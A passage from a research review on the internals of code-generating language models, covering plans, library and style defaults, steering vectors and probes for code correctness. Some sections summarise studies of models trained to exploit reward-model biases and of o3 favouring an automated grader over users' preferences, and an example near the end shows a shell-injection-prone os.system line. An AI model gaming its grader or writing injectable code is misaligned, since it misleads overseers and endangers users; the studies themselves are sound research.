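| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65% | 57% | 73% |

Plans from GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong OpenAI model, doubled the score of the smallest Qwen model. On a second benchmark of 217 functions, the Qwen model's score rose less, from 25% to 35%. Poor plans lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's own score, from 66% of the competition problems without a plan to 60% with plans from the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So the text of a plan has a causal effect on the code, even when the model would have done better without it.

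Models' own plans helped much less and sometimes lowered their scores. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) also found that simply prompting models to think step by step often made their code worse. Writing a plan doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks, and a mistake in the plan can carry over into the program.

Pass rates can show that a plan affects the code, but not that the code carries out each part of the plan. *Waypoint* (2026) describes a tool that lets developers revise an agent's plan before it edits anything. Of the commitments the researchers could check, agents implemented 31 of 33 from these plans and 11 of 18 from their ordinary plans, though these numbers are small. One program written from an ordinary plan passed all the valid tests for its task, even though the agent had left out the planned changes to the web and mobile versions.

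Agents also have habits that conflict with their instructions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which four models, now fairly old, tried to fix bugs in real projects. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and check the fix. Without this plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. Two still followed much of it, while the two DeepSeek models mostly just found the code and changed it. When the agents were told to fix the bug before writing the test, one model, Devstral-small, usually wrote the test first anyway. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, which suggests that a plan's influence can fade as the context fills up.

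In other cases, a model states one approach in its reasoning and then implements another, a type of error identified in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025). The reasoning can also leave out the approach. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a small Gemma model trained by reinforcement learning often answered with a table of expected outputs, while its reasoning contained only general remarks about debugging.

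*Passing Tests, Missing Semantics* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced requirements through the plans, programs and tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for 30 data-processing tasks. On average, the plans covered 89% of the requirements and the first versions of the programs met 77%. Among the programs that passed the model's own tests, the researchers found 39 broken requirements. In 13 of these cases, the plan included the requirement but no test checked it, so a developer could have caught the error by comparing the code with the plan. In another six, the requirement was missing from both the plan and the tests, so that comparison would not have revealed the error.

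It is also unclear whether a model that writes its own plan makes its decisions in the text or has already made them internally. Replacing the plan shows that the text matters, but not where the model's original choice came from. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied this question in written reasoning that ended in a choice between given answers. Probes for the final answer did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, and scored 0.857 one token before. The late success may show only that the model was about to write the answer, and the early failure doesn't prove that the model was still undecided.

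## Are preferences of style and tooling stored inside the model?

A request for a program usually leaves some choices open, such as the programming language, the libraries (ready-made code that a program can import), the variable names and the amount of commenting. Models tend to make the same choices repeatedly. They may have stored preferences that researchers can find and change, or they may just write what is most common in code that follows similar requests.

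### Default languages and libraries

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave coding tasks to eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without specifying a language. Each model used Python for 90–97% of the tasks. The researchers then asked for the initial code of five projects for which Python is a poor fit, mostly because they need speed or close control of memory. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. For a trading platform that had to respond very quickly, seven of the eight models chose Python most often. None ever used Rust, a language designed for fast programs that handle memory safely.

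The models also used a narrow range of libraries, only 32 to 39 each across 525 Python tasks. They imported NumPy, a library for numerical arrays, for 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The prompt told the models to use an external library, which probably raised that number, but the same libraries dominated when the researchers reworded the prompt. For a web server, 88% of responses used Flask, released in 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, a newer library whose popularity was growing faster.

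These defaults often differed from what the models recommended. When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank languages for each project, only 7 of 40 top recommendations matched the language the model mostly used. A model can therefore rank languages sensibly when asked, yet not use its top choice when writing code.

The defaults also depend on the setting. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that coding agents proposed to real projects. The agents used a much wider variety of libraries, probably because they were working in projects that already had them. Only 1.3% of the changes added a new library. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests in real projects. Its most common choice was to write its own code, which it did in 12 of the 20 tool categories.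 For example, when asked to add switches for turning features on and off, it built a small system instead of recommending a commercial service.

Amplifying, which published that study, cautions that it can't tell whether Claude Code favours a tool because it is good or because it is common in the training data. Amplifying (2026) later found that the models Kimi, GLM and Claude made different choices depending on whether it asked the same questions in English or Chinese. This would be surprising if each model had one fixed ranking of tools.

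*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) measured how strongly open code models favoured Python over a second language. On ten instructions that named no language, they favoured Python in 12 of 15 settings, and all three exceptions involved PHP. This preference was 10 to 100 times smaller than the effect of naming a language in the prompt. Such a weak preference seems hard to reconcile with Python's share of over 90% in the earlier study. One possible explanation is that chat models usually label a block of code with its language before the code begins, so most of the preference might appear at that label, with the rest of the program following from it.

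### Steering a model towards another library

Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, tested whether these defaults correspond to directions in activation space. They used five pairs of options:

| Choice | More common option | Less common option |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Python | C++ |
| Deep-learning library | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
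| Numerical arrays | NumPy | CuPy |
| Charts | Matplotlib | Seaborn |
| General C++ library | STL | Boost |

For each pair of libraries, they had ChatGPT write 100 prompts for one option, 100 for the other and 100 that mentioned neither. For Python and C++, they took 162 tasks from MultiPL-E, a benchmark available in many programming languages, and made neutral versions by removing the function headings and other clues to the language. They ran the prompts through CodeGemma 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged each prompt's activations over its last few tokens. At each layer, they took the difference between the mean activations for the two options' prompts as the steering vector.

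To choose a layer, they tried steering at each one on half of the prompts and kept the layer where steering most often produced the target language or library. They used the other half for the final test, adding α times the vector at every token. They used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether each output matched the target.

Without steering, the models mostly responded to neutral prompts with common options such as Python and NumPy, and rarely used C++, Boost or CuPy. Steering made all three models more likely to use the target option. In CodeGemma, it often determined the choice almost completely. Qwen was similarly easy to steer overall, though it was easier to steer towards common options than rare ones. The effect on Llama was weaker and less consistent.

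The vectors could even override an explicit instruction, for example by steering the model towards PyTorch when the prompt asked for TensorFlow. This worked best when the target was PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python, the STL or NumPy, and less reliably for Boost, Seaborn and CuPy. Qwen showed the strongest overrides and the largest differences between targets.

Rahman and colleagues varied the steering strength α from 1 to 4.5 for the two chart libraries in CodeGemma. Stronger steering produced the target library more often, but beyond a moderate strength the outputs became repetitive or incomplete. The judge assessed only which library an output used, so a program that imported Seaborn and then repeated itself could still count as a success. The study didn't measure whether the programs worked.

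These experiments show that a single direction can change which library a model uses, but they don't show that the direction explains the model's default choice. The researchers built the vectors from prompts that called for one option or the other, so a vector might represent "the user asked for Seaborn". Adding it would work much like adding an instruction, which could explain why it is so effective against the instruction in the prompt. A better test would use neutral prompts without steering. If the direction explains the default, the model should choose Python more often when its activations lie further towards Python, and removing the direction should make the choice less one-sided. Rahman and colleagues report neither test, and no comparison with random directions. Most of their prompts were also synthetic, and programmers' real requests may contain more clues about which tools they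 want.

Simpler interventions seem to work less well. Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation*, tried to make models write scientific code in C++. They first altered the single MLP weight most active for the "C++" token, but the effect varied with the wording of the prompt and the size of the model. They got more reliable results in Llama 3.2 3B by computing several steering directions and training small probes to choose between them for each prompt.

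### Why are rare options harder to induce?

One explanation comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which treats steering as a shift in log-odds. In the simplest version of this idea, if p is the probability that the model chooses the target,

log(p / (1 − p)) after steering = log(p / (1 − p)) before steering + cα

where c depends on the vector. Suppose steering adds 2 to the log-odds. An option that the model would otherwise choose 30% of the time rises to 76%, but one it would choose 3% of the time rises only to 19%. To reach 50%, the rarer option needs a push of about 3.5, and a push that strong may already damage the program. This account fits Rahman and colleagues' results, but nobody has tested it on their data.

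Models may also represent the rarer libraries less distinctly. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering worked better when the activations for the positive and negative examples were further apart. A model that has seen little CuPy code may not separate it clearly from NumPy, whose commands CuPy copies. Braun and colleagues also found that vectors with the intended effect on average often had the opposite effect on individual prompts.

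Some of the difference may come from the judging. Seaborn is built on Matplotlib, and programs often call both. Most programs that use Boost also use the STL. This overlap could have made Matplotlib and STL programs easier to recognise as matches than Seaborn and Boost programs.

### Recognising, inducing and preferring a style

Style in the narrower sense includes naming, comments, verbosity and idiom. Python programmers usually write a variable name as `total_price`, a format called snake_case, while `totalPrice` is in camelCase. Someone who says that a model prefers snake_case could be making any of three claims:

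1. The model can recognise the style, so its activations differ between `total_price` and `totalPrice`.
2. A direction can induce the style, so adding it makes the model write more names like `total_price`.
3. The model prefers the style, in the sense that something it represents about the style explains why it writes `total_price` when nobody intervenes.

There is good evidence that models can recognise some styles. Vasson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Troshin and Chirkova that used probes to read properties of names from code models. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes a feature in a very small model, SmolLM2-135M, that seems to respond to docstrings, the comments that explain what a Python function does. At low strengths, the feature also responds to text that isn't code. *Back to the Future* (2026) uses language models' embeddings and predictions to model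 how readable code is.

The evidence for inducing a style is strong for languages and common libraries but limited for naming and comments. The best guide to how naming and comments might respond is a study of prose, *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026), which tested steering vectors for 36 styles in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Formal tone and bullet points, which are common and affect the whole text, were among the easiest styles to induce, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Many vectors had much less effect on summaries and emails than on answers to simple questions, and adding several vectors at once weakened each style and made the text less coherent.

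If the same is true of code, it should be easier to make a model comment heavily throughout a program than to change a habit that matters only in a few places, such as how it handles an empty list. Combining vectors for short names, few comments and a particular library could also be hard.

The third claim needs more evidence than steering provides. Yin and colleagues, for example, found neurons that models need to write a particular language well, but those neurons might play no part in choosing the language. To support a claim about preference, researchers have to change whatever supposedly causes the choice and see whether the choice changes.

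### Where do style preferences come from?

The simplest explanation for these preferences is the text a model learns from. Twist and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the preference for Python. Python overtook other languages in GitHub contributors only in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub would be more balanced than the models' output. They suspect that developers either added extra Python to the training data or encouraged it in later training, but this remains a guess because companies rarely publish the mix of code they use. Token sampling may also contribute. In the project tasks, the open models used a less varied set of libraries than the commercial ones, and they also sampled less randomly by default.

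Later training often uses a reward model, which scores a language model's outputs so that training can favour high-scoring ones. Reward models can respond to how a text looks as well as its content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined five traits, including length, list formatting and jargon. On average, these traits correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model preferred an answer with extra spaces between its words. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models favour text in the style of particular language models. On average, this accounted for about 1% of the variation in how they ranked answers, but 4–16% for individual models.

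Researchers can find some of these biases inside reward models. *SteerRM* (2026) compares pairs of answers that differ in format, identifies the sparse autoencoder features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them during scoring. All of this work concerns general text. A reward model might favour heavily commented or neatly laid-out code, but developers can also reward code for passing tests, which usually don't check how it looks.

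A model trained on such rewards could learn a style as a habit, or it could learn what the reward model scores highly and write accordingly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to write for the reward model. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models, including a preference for camelCase in Python. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, and it also began to exploit the other five.

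Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how this model did so. Features representing reward-model biases were active whenever the text was a conversation between a user and an assistant. One of the five biases left out of the second stage of training was a supposed preference for a rhyme about the task at the end of a poem. Inhibiting the features reduced the probability that the model would begin such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

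The model had also learned in training to put chocolate in recipes. The main influence here was a direct path from general cooking features to the word "chocolate", which didn't depend on the features for reward-model biases. But suppressing the bias features changed the model's answer about the best soup ingredient from "chocolate" to "vegetables". A behaviour can therefore come partly from a habit and partly from a represented goal. The published graphs for this model don't include any code.

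The best causal evidence on code style comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They looked at three choices in Python: building a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a loop, using single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. They treat all three as neutral matters of style, although the last also affects what the program does.

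For each choice, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the automated grader used in training rewards comprehensions, while users prefer loops. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how AI models behave, so the copies can't simply imitate an example. The researchers then compared the code:

gap = (share with comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share with comprehensions when users prefer them)

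A positive gap means the model followed the grader more than the users. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law, and converted the shares to log-odds before averaging. Over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's average lead over each of the three rivals grew between the earliest and latest versions of o3. Gaps between the rivals changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

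The size of the effect also varies between models. On short tasks, the average gap for comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 2 in Kimi K2.5.

This is evidence for the third claim, because changing what a model had learned about the grader changed its coding style. But the researchers supplied that information themselves, so the experiment doesn't explain why o3 normally chooses one kind of quotation mark. It also doesn't show where in the network the choice happens, because they changed the models through training and measured only the resulting code.

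### Elegance

No published study seems to have isolated a representation of elegance or beauty in code. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the subject by asking models which of two solutions to the same Python problem they prefer. But a model's stated preference may be a poor guide to the code it writes, as Twist and colleagues found with programming languages.

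A researcher could look for a direction that represents elegance by comparing the model's activations on elegant and clumsy solutions. But elegant solutions are often shorter, and may use more familiar idioms or contain fewer mistakes. The direction could reflect any of these differences, so the researcher would need pairs of working programs matched for length and familiarity, and programmers who agreed on which program in each pair was more elegant.

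## Does a model register that its code is wrong?

Suppose a model answers a request for an `is_even` function with

```
def is_even(n):
    return n % 2 == 1
```

This code runs, but it gives the wrong answer for every whole number. If the model's activations differed consistently between writing this line and writing the correct `== 0`, a tool could flag the error without running any tests. Several teams report such signals. In most of their studies, "wrong" means the program fails its tests, so a security flaw that no test covers doesn't count.

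A signal may predict failure without tracking the error itself. Models fail more often on hard tasks, so a signal of difficulty would predict failure even if it were the same for right and wrong answers to a given task. A signal of unfamiliar code might also predict failure, though unfamiliar code can be correct, as with `return not n & 1`, a fairly unusual way to write `is_even`. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same task rules out difficulty as the explanation, but most studies pool answers to many tasks.

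### A feature for wrong code

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features associated with correct and incorrect code in the base version of Gemma-2-2B. They gave the model MBPP tasks, each with a description, three tests and the comment `# Solution:`. The model wrote one program per task, always choosing the most likely token, and a program counted as correct if it passed all three tests. They then used ready-made sparse autoencoders to split the activation at the last token of each prompt into features at each of the 26 layers, and discarded features that were active on more than 2% of a sample of general text.

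Half of the tasks served to select features. To find features that predict errors, Tahimic and Cheng compared how strongly each feature fired before wrong and right programs:

t = (mean strength before wrong programs − mean strength before right programs) / √(V₁/N₁ + V₂/N₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two groups and N₁ and N₂ are their sizes. The feature with the highest t became the detector for wrong code, and the same formula with the groups swapped gave a detector for right code. For steering, they wanted features that behave more like switches, so they compared how often a feature fired at all:

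separation = (share of right programs with the feature active) − (share of wrong programs with the feature active)

The best feature for steering towards correct code was active 22.1 percentage points more often before correct programs than before incorrect ones.

They scored the detectors by precision P, the share of flagged programs that really belong to the category, and recall R, the share of the category that the detector flags. F1 combines the two as 2PR / (P + R). The last column below gives the F1 of a detector that flags every program:

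| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Right code | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

Tahimic and Cheng conclude from the F1 scores that the model represents errors reliably but has no matching representation of correctness. However, the gap between the scores comes from how common errors were. Because 70.1% of the model's programs were wrong, labeling every program wrong gives a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824, slightly better than the error detector achieved. Despite its lower F1, the detector for correct code beat the equivalent rule of labeling every program correct.

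The same problem affects two of their other findings. They report that the detector for wrong code still worked in the instruction-tuned model, with an F1 of 0.772. But that model failed 61.6% of the tasks, so flagging every program as wrong would score 0.762. They also report that F1 rose to 0.986 when they made the sampling very random. Flagging every program would give that score if 97% of them were wrong, which is plausible for a small model at that setting.

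A fairer measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. It doesn't depend on how common errors are, and guessing gives 0.5. Both detectors had an AUROC of about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing.

The feature is also unlikely to detect errors in code. Tahimic and Cheng describe it as a detector of anomalies typical of faulty programs, and when they applied the logit lens to it, the top tokens included "None" and some foreign words. But they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so the feature could reflect only the task or how the model was about to approach it.

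### Steering towards right code

Tahimic and Cheng then added the steering direction to the activations as the model wrote. They chose the strength that fixed the most programs, without counting the programs it broke. In one case, steering replaced a table of zeros with a correct loop for counting the characters in a string. Overall, steering fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones.

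These percentages match a test set of 116 right programs and 272 wrong ones, of which steering broke 17 and fixed 11. The number that passed would therefore fall from 116 to 110. If p is the pass rate before steering, and the two percentages stay the same, steering does net harm when

0.1466 p > 0.0404 (1 − p)

which is true for any p above about 22%. Most models that programmers would want to use pass far more often than that.

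The researchers suggest steering only when the detector predicts an error. With the precision and recall they report, however, the detector would flag about 381 of the 388 programs, including 113 of the 116 correct ones, so steering only the flagged programs would be almost the same as steering all of them. A higher threshold would flag fewer programs, but with an AUROC of 0.6 the detector would also miss many of the errors.

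When the researchers tried to steer the model towards wrong code, it mostly produced the digit 8 over and over. The feature they used mainly promoted tokens that were variants of "eight", and they steered ten times as strongly as they had for right code. At that strength, a control feature unrelated to correctness also wrecked the output. The researchers acknowledge that they did not find a direction for wrong code.

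Tahimic and Cheng also measured how steering changed attention at the last token of the prompt. They added up the attention weights of every head in the steered layer and calculated the share on each part of the prompt. Steering towards correct code raised the share on the test cases by 14.60 percentage points, and steering towards incorrect code lowered it by 12.69. The share on the task description fell in both cases, by less than 8 points. They infer that successful code generation depends on attending to the tests rather than the description, and advise programmers to prioritize concrete tests over long descriptions in their prompts.

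This experiment doesn't support the advice, though the advice may be sensible. It compared steered runs with unsteered runs, not successes with failures, and the steering that raised attention to the tests broke more programs than it fixed. The two measurements also came from different layers, and one came from the steering that made the model repeat 8s. A direct test would block attention to the tests in some runs and to the description in others, then count how many programs still passed.

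Tahimic and Cheng ablated the direction for correct code by changing the model's weights so that no layer could add anything along it. This broke 83.6% of the previously correct programs, compared with 19.0% when they ablated the control feature. They conclude that the direction is necessary for generating correct code.

The feature may be necessary for generating any code. After it was ablated, the model often wrote only comments, or nothing. The comments were relevant to the task, so the model still had some knowledge of it. The feature also promotes spaces, tabs and comment markers, which suggests that it means something like "write code here". Such a feature would be active more often before correct programs, because a model that doesn't start writing code can't pass the tests. If the feature represented correctness, removing it should leave plausible programs with mistakes. A better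 control would be a feature that is active equally often at the start of correct and incorrect programs.

### The shape of the computation

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, looked for errors in the overall structure of a computation instead of in any one feature. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B on MBPP tasks in Python and on versions of the tasks for Java and C++. For each line of a program, they built an attribution graph that traced the model's most likely next tokens, up to ten of them, back through transcoder features to the text so far. They pruned each graph and summarised it in a fixed list of numbers, including:

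- the number of active features, how strongly they fired and which layers they came from;
- the influence of the error terms, which cover what the transcoders miss;
- the density of the graph, or the number of arrows divided by the number possible;
- the number of disconnected pieces, and how many of the shortest paths pass through a single node;
- the probability of the top token and how evenly the model spread its probability.

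A classifier made of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the previous ones, then predicted whether the line was right. These are its AUROC scores, with those of the best baseline, based either on the model's confidence or on how its activations changed as it processed the text:

| | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeCircuit | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Best baseline | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
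| CodeCircuit trained on another language | 0.53–0.55 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.57–0.59 |

When a classifier was trained on one language and tested on another, its lead over the best baseline mostly disappeared, although He et al. describe the signals as robust across languages. Even on the language it was trained on, a classifier would have to flag 78–81% of the correct lines to catch 95% of the incorrect ones.

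The labels are a bigger concern. He and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to mark every line as right or wrong, instead of running the programs to find out which were wrong. The classifier therefore learned to predict GPT-4o's labels. They also told GPT-4o that once a line broke the task's requirements, it must mark every later line as wrong, so even a correct `return total` is marked wrong if it follows a mistake.

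This rule makes later lines more likely to be labelled "wrong". An attribution graph covers all the text so far, so later lines will usually have larger graphs with more active features. The classifier could therefore score well by detecting how far down the program a line is. That might also explain why its score on Python rose from about 0.80 to 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the method improves on complex code. They didn't compare the classifier with one given only the line number, which would help show how much of the score comes from position.

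He and colleagues also tried to repair an error in the model's binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The model had written `high = mid` where it needed `high = mid - 1`, which can make the loop run forever. Using the graph, they identified a feature in the middle layers that they interpreted as "greedy matching", and when they set it to zero, the model wrote the correct line. They say that boosting other features fixed errors too, but they don't report a success rate or a comparison with random features. Binary search is in many textbooks, so `- 1` was probably already a likely continuation, and a small disturbance might have been enough to produce it.

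### Is it the error or the task?

Like the detector for wrong code in Gemma, the probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* used only the prompt, but it predicted failure much better. Its AUROC was 0.88 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 444 competition problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. However, the problems ranged from easy to hard and the model answered each one only once, so the probe may have predicted the difficulty of the problem rather than the quality of the answer.

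A probe that reads the finished answer could do better. In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers per task from five open code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Their tool, OPENIA, feeds the activation at an answer's last token to a small neural network that predicts whether the code is correct. On new tasks from a benchmark it had been trained on, OPENIA was right 73–79% of the time, up to 11 percentage points better than the best classifier that read only the code. Those classifiers had no access to the task description, though, so OPENIA's advantage may come from information about the task in the activations.

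Bui and colleagues' other results also suggest that difficulty plays a large part. When they had the models rate the difficulty of each task, OPENIA did best on the easy and hard tasks and worst on those in between. A difficulty signal would be expected to produce this pattern, because it is little help in predicting the outcome of tasks that a model gets right about half the time. When OPENIA was used to choose the best of several answers to the same task, the pass rate rose by only 1 to 6 percentage points.

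The clearest test comes from Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*. They studied two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, with up to ten answers to each problem. They trained probes on activations from three places and calculated the AUROC in two ways, first over all answers and then only over pairs of right and wrong answers to the same problem:

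| Where the probe reads | Qwen, all answers | Qwen, same problem | gpt-oss, all answers | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, before any code | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Last token of the code | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| After a request to judge the code | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

For Qwen, almost all of the signal was present before the model had written anything. A probe on the finished code scored barely higher over all answers, and it could only weakly distinguish right from wrong answers to the same problem. If a study reported only the score over all answers, readers could easily and wrongly conclude that the model recognises its own errors.

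The results for gpt-oss are more encouraging. Its probe picked the right answer from a pair 78% of the time, and difficulty can't explain this because both answers were to the same problem. This is some of the best evidence so far that a model's activations contain information about whether a particular program is correct. The probe may still have relied on something that tends to accompany failure, such as unusual length. Campos and colleagues didn't test for this. The probe's accuracy fell to 62% on a language it hadn't been trained on.

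### Is it the error or unfamiliar code?

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, controlled for task difficulty by comparing solutions to the same task in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, subtracted the activations for one from those for the other, and found the direction along which these differences varied most. They tested this direction by using it to score four new solutions to a task, one of them correct, and choosing the solution with the highest score.

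On BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that call external libraries, using the direction to choose a solution gave the right one 50–56% of the time, compared with 27.5% for random choice. Choosing by the models' stated confidence was less accurate, at 24–41%. On the easier HumanEval tasks, choosing by the direction was right 41–61% of the time.

But the right solution was always the benchmark's own reference solution, while other language models had written the wrong ones, so a direction that separated reference code from model-written code would also have done well. The models' token probabilities differed between the two kinds of code. On BigCodeBench, the most probable solution was the right one only 5–6% of the time, far below chance.

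A second test used the direction to choose among answers sampled from one model. On BigCodeBench, the best version raised the pass rate by 51% relative to taking a single answer. Choosing at random from the samples raised it by 32.5%, so the direction itself contributed much less than 51%.

In a follow-up study, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the error by taking correct programs and introducing one small fault into each, such as changing `==` to `!=` or deleting a statement. They kept only the altered programs that failed their tests, which left 27,928 for BigCodeBench. In some experiments they added rewritten versions with different wording or structure that failed in the same way, so that the direction couldn't depend on surface details.

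On BigCodeBench, a direction built from these pairs distinguished other correct programs from their altered versions well, but it did not carry over to the original task of picking the right solution out of four. Each set of pairs seems to have given a direction suited to that set, since cleaner examples should have made a general direction for wrong code easier to find if the models had one. The direction from the altered programs could be one for code that looks odd, as code with a deleted line or a reversed comparison often does. Separating wrongness from oddness would take wrong programs that look ordinary, such as the `is_even` function with `== 1`, and correct programs that look strange.

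### Do the signals survive a change of task or model?

A tool for programmers would have to work on tasks unlike those its makers trained it on. Bui and colleagues tested this by training OPENIA on MBPP and applying it to HumanEval. They also tested it on DevEval, a benchmark in which the model has to add code to existing projects. In the table, the figures for constant guessing show how often OPENIA would be right if it always gave the more common answer, calculated from all the solutions that Bui and colleagues collected:

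| Model | MBPP to HumanEval | Constant guess | Existing projects | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 66% | 53% | 86% | 88% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 65% | 79% | 75% | 75% |
| Code Llama 7B | 69% | 61% | 81% | 80% |
| Code Llama 13B | 64% | 59% | 81% | 84% |
| Magicoder 7B | 56% | 73% | 77% | 76% |

When transferred to HumanEval, OPENIA was more accurate than always guessing the same label for three models and much less accurate than that for the other two. Its high accuracy on existing projects mostly reflects how often the models failed there. The failure rate in the held-out tasks may be a few points higher or lower, but that would still leave little room for a useful signal.

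Bui and colleagues found that OPENIA also worked on programming languages it hadn't been trained on, with an average F1 of 0.75. But its training data included the same HumanEval tasks in other languages, so it may have learned which tasks the model usually fails. When Campos and colleagues trained and tested their probe on different problems as well as different languages, its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.79 for Qwen and from 0.86 to 0.69 for gpt-oss.

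A much simpler signal held up better. Campos and colleagues asked each model whether a program was correct and recorded the probability it gave to the answer "Yes". This method needs no training and scored 0.76 for Qwen and 0.69 for gpt-oss across the same changes of language. The probe still scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model.

The direction found by contrasting right and wrong solutions was also fragile. In the follow-up study, Ribeiro and colleagues tried 576 combinations of model, benchmark, training data and method. The best method on BigCodeBench was not the best on HumanEval. With the best BigCodeBench method, the direction for Mistral 7B picked the right BigCodeBench solution 74% of the time when they built it from other BigCodeBench tasks and 36% when they built it from MBPP tasks. When they used tasks invented by a language model,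 it was right 25% of the time, no better than guessing.

Probes on coding agents seem to transfer better. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus report that probes detected whether the code an agent is working on passes its tests with AUROC scores of up to 0.83. Probes for whether the agent has broken something that used to work reached 0.75 with Laguna-XS.2 and slightly higher with the other model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Moving the probes for passing tests from one benchmark of real software tasks to another lowered their scores by only 0.04 to 0.09.

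However, these probes could have used easier clues. The agents ran tests as they worked, so the results were often in the context. The label was also always "failing" before an agent's first edit, because the tasks start from code that doesn't pass. A probe could therefore score much better by detecting whether the agent had edited anything. Comparing only steps after the first edit but before the agent had run any tests would show how much of the signal remains without these clues.

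### Does the model use the signal?

When Campos and colleagues asked the models to judge their own programs with a single word, the answers were often wrong. Qwen accepted 72% of its BigCodeBench programs, although only 40% passed. gpt-oss made the opposite mistake on LiveCodeBench, accepting 45% of its programs although 80% passed. Letting gpt-oss reason first, for about 1,100 tokens per program, raised its accuracy (averaged over right and wrong programs) from 62% to 68%.

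They then looked for the part of the activation that determines this verdict. They trained a method to find six dimensions such that copying their values from one program's run into another's would also transfer the verdict:

new x = x + R Rᵀ (x′ − x)

Here x is the activation for the first program, x′ is the activation for the second, and the six columns of R are the directions to copy along. In the later layers tested, copying along these directions produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time in both models.

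In Qwen, these dimensions also helped predict whether the verdict was right. After a change of language, a probe on them had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for a probe on the whole activation. In gpt-oss, the same kind of probe scored 0.52 to 0.58 at the layers where the copying worked best. Those dimensions controlled what gpt-oss answered about a program but contained almost no information about whether the answer was right.

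These findings all concern judgements of finished programs. No study has shown that a signal of error leads a model to change its approach while it is writing. A model may also fail to fix an error after being told about it. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed a LiveCodeBench problem, the researcher gave it its own code and the error message and let it try up to four more times. It solved only 20 of the 266 problems it had first failed.

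## What happens inside when readability, security and correctness conflict?

A program can pass all its tests and still be hard to read or easy to attack. Suppose a model has to list the files in a folder whose name the user types in. It could write either of these lines:

```
os.system("ls " + folder)
subprocess.run(["ls", folder])
```

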